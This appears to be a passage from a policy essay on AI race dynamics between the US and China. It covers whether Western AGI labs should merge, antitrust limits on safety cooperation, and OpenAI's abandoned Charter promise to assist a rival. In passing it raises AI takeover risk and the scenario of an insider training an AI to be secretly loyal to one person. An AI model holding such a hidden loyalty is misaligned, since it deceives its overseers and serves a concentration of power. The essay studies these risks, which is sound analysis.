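Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this table leaves out much of the danger. Racing also increases the risks of AI takeover, misuse and preventive war, and the winner may not gain complete dominance. Suppose these dangers lower both countries' payoffs by 1.5 points whenever either one races. A country that races alone then gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get if neither raced. Racing is still better for a country whose rival is certain to race, since it gets 0.5 by racing and −1.5 by holding back.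 Tan studies a race in which the rival won't stop, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that countries can still influence whether their rivals race.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three risks that the United States and China would each run by racing: being overtaken, provoking a war and losing control of its own AI. AI capabilities are harder to compare than missile stockpiles, so the two governments could easily disagree about who is ahead. If one government feared that the other's AI would soon locate its nuclear submarines, it might strike early in a crisis, even if the fear was unfounded.

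Rendall and colleagues don't think China appears determined to race to superintelligence yet. If they are right, merging American labs could make matters worse, because although it would end competition among those labs, Beijing might see it as the start of a national drive for dominance. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme of this kind, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

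### The case for keeping rivals

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would happen if all Western work on AGI came under one organisation. It concludes, with great uncertainty, that this would probably do net harm, mainly because it would give too much power to too few people. It also argues that anyone very confident that centralising would be good is mistaken.

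A single project would have more resources than any lab has now, and probably closer ties to the US government. It would face less pressure to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would have less access to them. It would also be harder to monitor. Someone inside might train an AI to be secretly loyal to one person, and no rival experts would have both the skill and the incentive to expose this.

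Rules could limit some of these dangers, for example by requiring the project to publish its risk assessments, accept a ban on political lobbying, and let many companies adapt and sell its models. But a monopoly would only be following a policy, without the competition that forces other companies to sell good products to survive. Forethought has not seen a plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own rules.

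A single project could be more or less secure than several. It would have fewer systems to defend and could get the government's best protection. But a thief would have more to gain from breaking in, and a very large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller ones. China might also respond by centralising its own AI development and trying harder to steal the results.

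Forethought doesn't expect centralisation to reduce the risk of AI takeover by much. It thinks regulation could prevent the worst effects of racing among Western labs, and that competition over safety would offset some of the rest. Someone who thinks racing is the main reason AGI is dangerous should expect centralisation to reduce the risk more. But if having one project cut the risk of takeover from, say, 20% to 14% but raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 3% to 9%, the changes would cancel out for someone who considered the outcomes equally bad.

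One alternative is for several governments to own the project. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines how desirable that would be and what the best version of such a project would look like. An international project might prevent one country from controlling AGI, but governments would have to negotiate it first, so it is unlikely to be ready if AGI arrives in 2027.

*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) suggests that concentration might make companies take better account of the dangers of AI, because competition encourages them to release products sooner and spend less on safety research. But if much of the economy relied on one model, a single flaw could cause failures everywhere at once. A dominant company would also find it easier to influence its regulators. The paper therefore proposes regulating the leading developers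 somewhat like public utilities, with safety standards that don't depend on competition.

The events of 2026 give only limited support to the argument that rivals expose one another's faults. The public learned of many failures from Hugging Face, a newspaper's questions, employees or outside evaluators, not from competing labs. Rivals did help indirectly. Coxon could leave OpenAI for Anthropic, and METR's agreement with Anthropic gave critics a standard for judging the weaker access OpenAI offered. If there were only one project, researchers would have nowhere else to do the same work, so threatening to resign would be riskier for them.

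### Consolidation before an early AGI

The American market is far from having one developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each led Artificial Analysis's index at some point in 2026, and Amodei says the leading American labs are often only a few months apart.

This situation is the most dangerous one in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because a developer with a small lead can't be very cautious without risking that lead. But scores on an index don't correspond directly to values of Δ in the model.

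Vipra and Korinek expected the market to tend towards a natural monopoly, because training a leading model is very expensive and serving each extra customer is cheap. When they were writing in mid-2023, OpenAI was clearly ahead. Three years later it had at least two close American rivals. High costs have kept most companies out, but investors have funded several labs at once.

The leading AI developers seem unlikely to consolidate quickly. Anthropic raised enough money in November that it is unlikely to fail within a year. A merger between two of the leaders would face long reviews by competition authorities in several countries. The US government could take over the leading projects much faster in an emergency, but Trump has so far preferred to leave the companies in charge. If AGI arrives in 2027, the market will therefore probably look much like today's.

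One lab could also pull so far ahead that the others could no longer compete. Suppose a lab is three months ahead of its rival when it trains a model that doubles the speed of its research. By the time the rival has a similar model, the leader has done work that would have taken six months at the old pace, so its lead has doubled. Recursive self-improvement could therefore reduce the number of serious contenders to one without a merger. So far the labs have stayed close even though all of them use AI in their research. If one did pull ahead, it could slow down without being overtaken, but nobody would have agreed on how to check its power.

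Even a merger that came in time could have a drawback. The merged lab would have more chips than either lab had before, and Forethought expects that pooling computing power could speed up development. A larger lead over China might let the merged lab pause for longer just before AGI. But if the labs had merged to beat China, its leaders might find it politically harder to pause.

### Cooperation and competition law

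Labs can cooperate on safety without becoming one company. Felstead (2025) describes several ways to do so in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Some of this cooperation has already begun. OpenAI and Anthropic tested the alignment of each other's models in 2025. The same year, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement.

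US competition law makes some forms of cooperation risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially strict with competitors who agree to fix prices, limit output or divide a market. Felstead lists limits on output and the exchange of commercially sensitive information among the main concerns for AI labs. No court has ruled on these arrangements between AI labs, so the legal risks in the table are inferences from the general rules.

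| Form of cooperation | How it could reduce danger | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Testing each other's models | Finds problems the developer has missed | Low, if labs keep product plans out of it |
| Reporting accidents and near misses | Stops labs from repeating one another's mistakes | Low |
| Sharing alignment methods | Makes good methods standard more quickly | Low to moderate, since methods may reveal how a product works |
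| Pooling computing power for safety tests | Allows faster and more thorough testing | Moderate |
| Agreeing on safety standards | Makes it harder to gain by cutting corners | Moderate, especially if they keep out smaller companies |
| Pausing together when a model crosses a threshold | Gives every lab time to fix the problem | High, because it limits output |

The most useful agreement for slowing a race is therefore also the riskiest legally, and a good motive may not protect it. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding among engineers. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work, but the court held that this was no defence. Labs that agreed to slow down because competition made AI unsafe would have to show how their case differed.

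Felstead points out that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can discourage cooperation. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination the law allows. That year, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Felstead suggests new guidance, or a law modelled on existing protections for joint research and information sharing.

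Antitrust guidance could arrive much sooner than a merger could be completed. In 2020, when companies wanted to work together against Covid-19, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission promised to answer some requests within seven days. They could quickly make AI labs a similar offer, but the government would have to want the labs to cooperate. If Congress imposed a waiting period, the labs would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because they would be obeying a law rather than making an agreement with their competitors.

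### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI once promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. This would have had much the same effect as a merger. OpenAI made the promise in its Charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, because it worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without enough time for safety. It would work out the details case by case, but the typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

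In the example of three teams, this would be like merging the best two, which cut the risk from 90% to 60%. OpenAI would give up its chance of winning, and the leader would no longer worry about its closest rival. The trigger also suits early AGI better than most promises do, because two years' notice would leave time to use the second lab's staff and chips for safety work.

But the promise would be hard to apply in 2026 because it assumes that one project is clearly ahead. When several labs are a few months apart, each may have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, and OpenAI could reasonably say that none of them would build it first. OpenAI would also decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough to deserve help. If it believed that its own AI would be safer, as Tan's saviours do, it would never have to stop. Competition law could be another obstacle, since an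 agreement by one leading lab to stop competing with another resembles dividing up a market.

OpenAI seems to have abandoned the promise without formally withdrawing it. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, sets out five new principles, none of which mentions standing aside. In them, OpenAI says only that it expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of the commitment. In June, OpenAI (2026) said the new principles guide its work. But the Charter was still on its website in August, with the promise in it.

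The new principles also differ on how many developers there should be. Altman wants to avoid a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. In a blog post that Euronews quotes, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued for sharing the technology widely. In November, OpenAI said that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. It wants many companies to succeed while they cooperate on common safety standards, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. This position is defensible given the risk of dictatorship, though it also suits OpenAI's interest in continuing to compete.

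OpenAI could still offer a more practical version of the old promise. For example, leading labs could agree to share part of their AGI profits with one another, so that a lab that came second would lose less and none would have to withdraw. They could also let outside evaluators decide when a project was close to AGI and safe enough to assist. That would make it harder for a lab to decide that its rivals never qualified.

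Such an agreement would need to survive until AGI was near. Under another of OpenAI's arrangements, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. That arrangement appeared to end on 27 April 2026, the day after the new principles came out, as Willison noted. Two months earlier, Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause. The Microsoft clause was in a contract, but the two companies could renegotiate it whenever both wanted to. A promise between labs would be more reliable if a government or another outsider had to approve any change.
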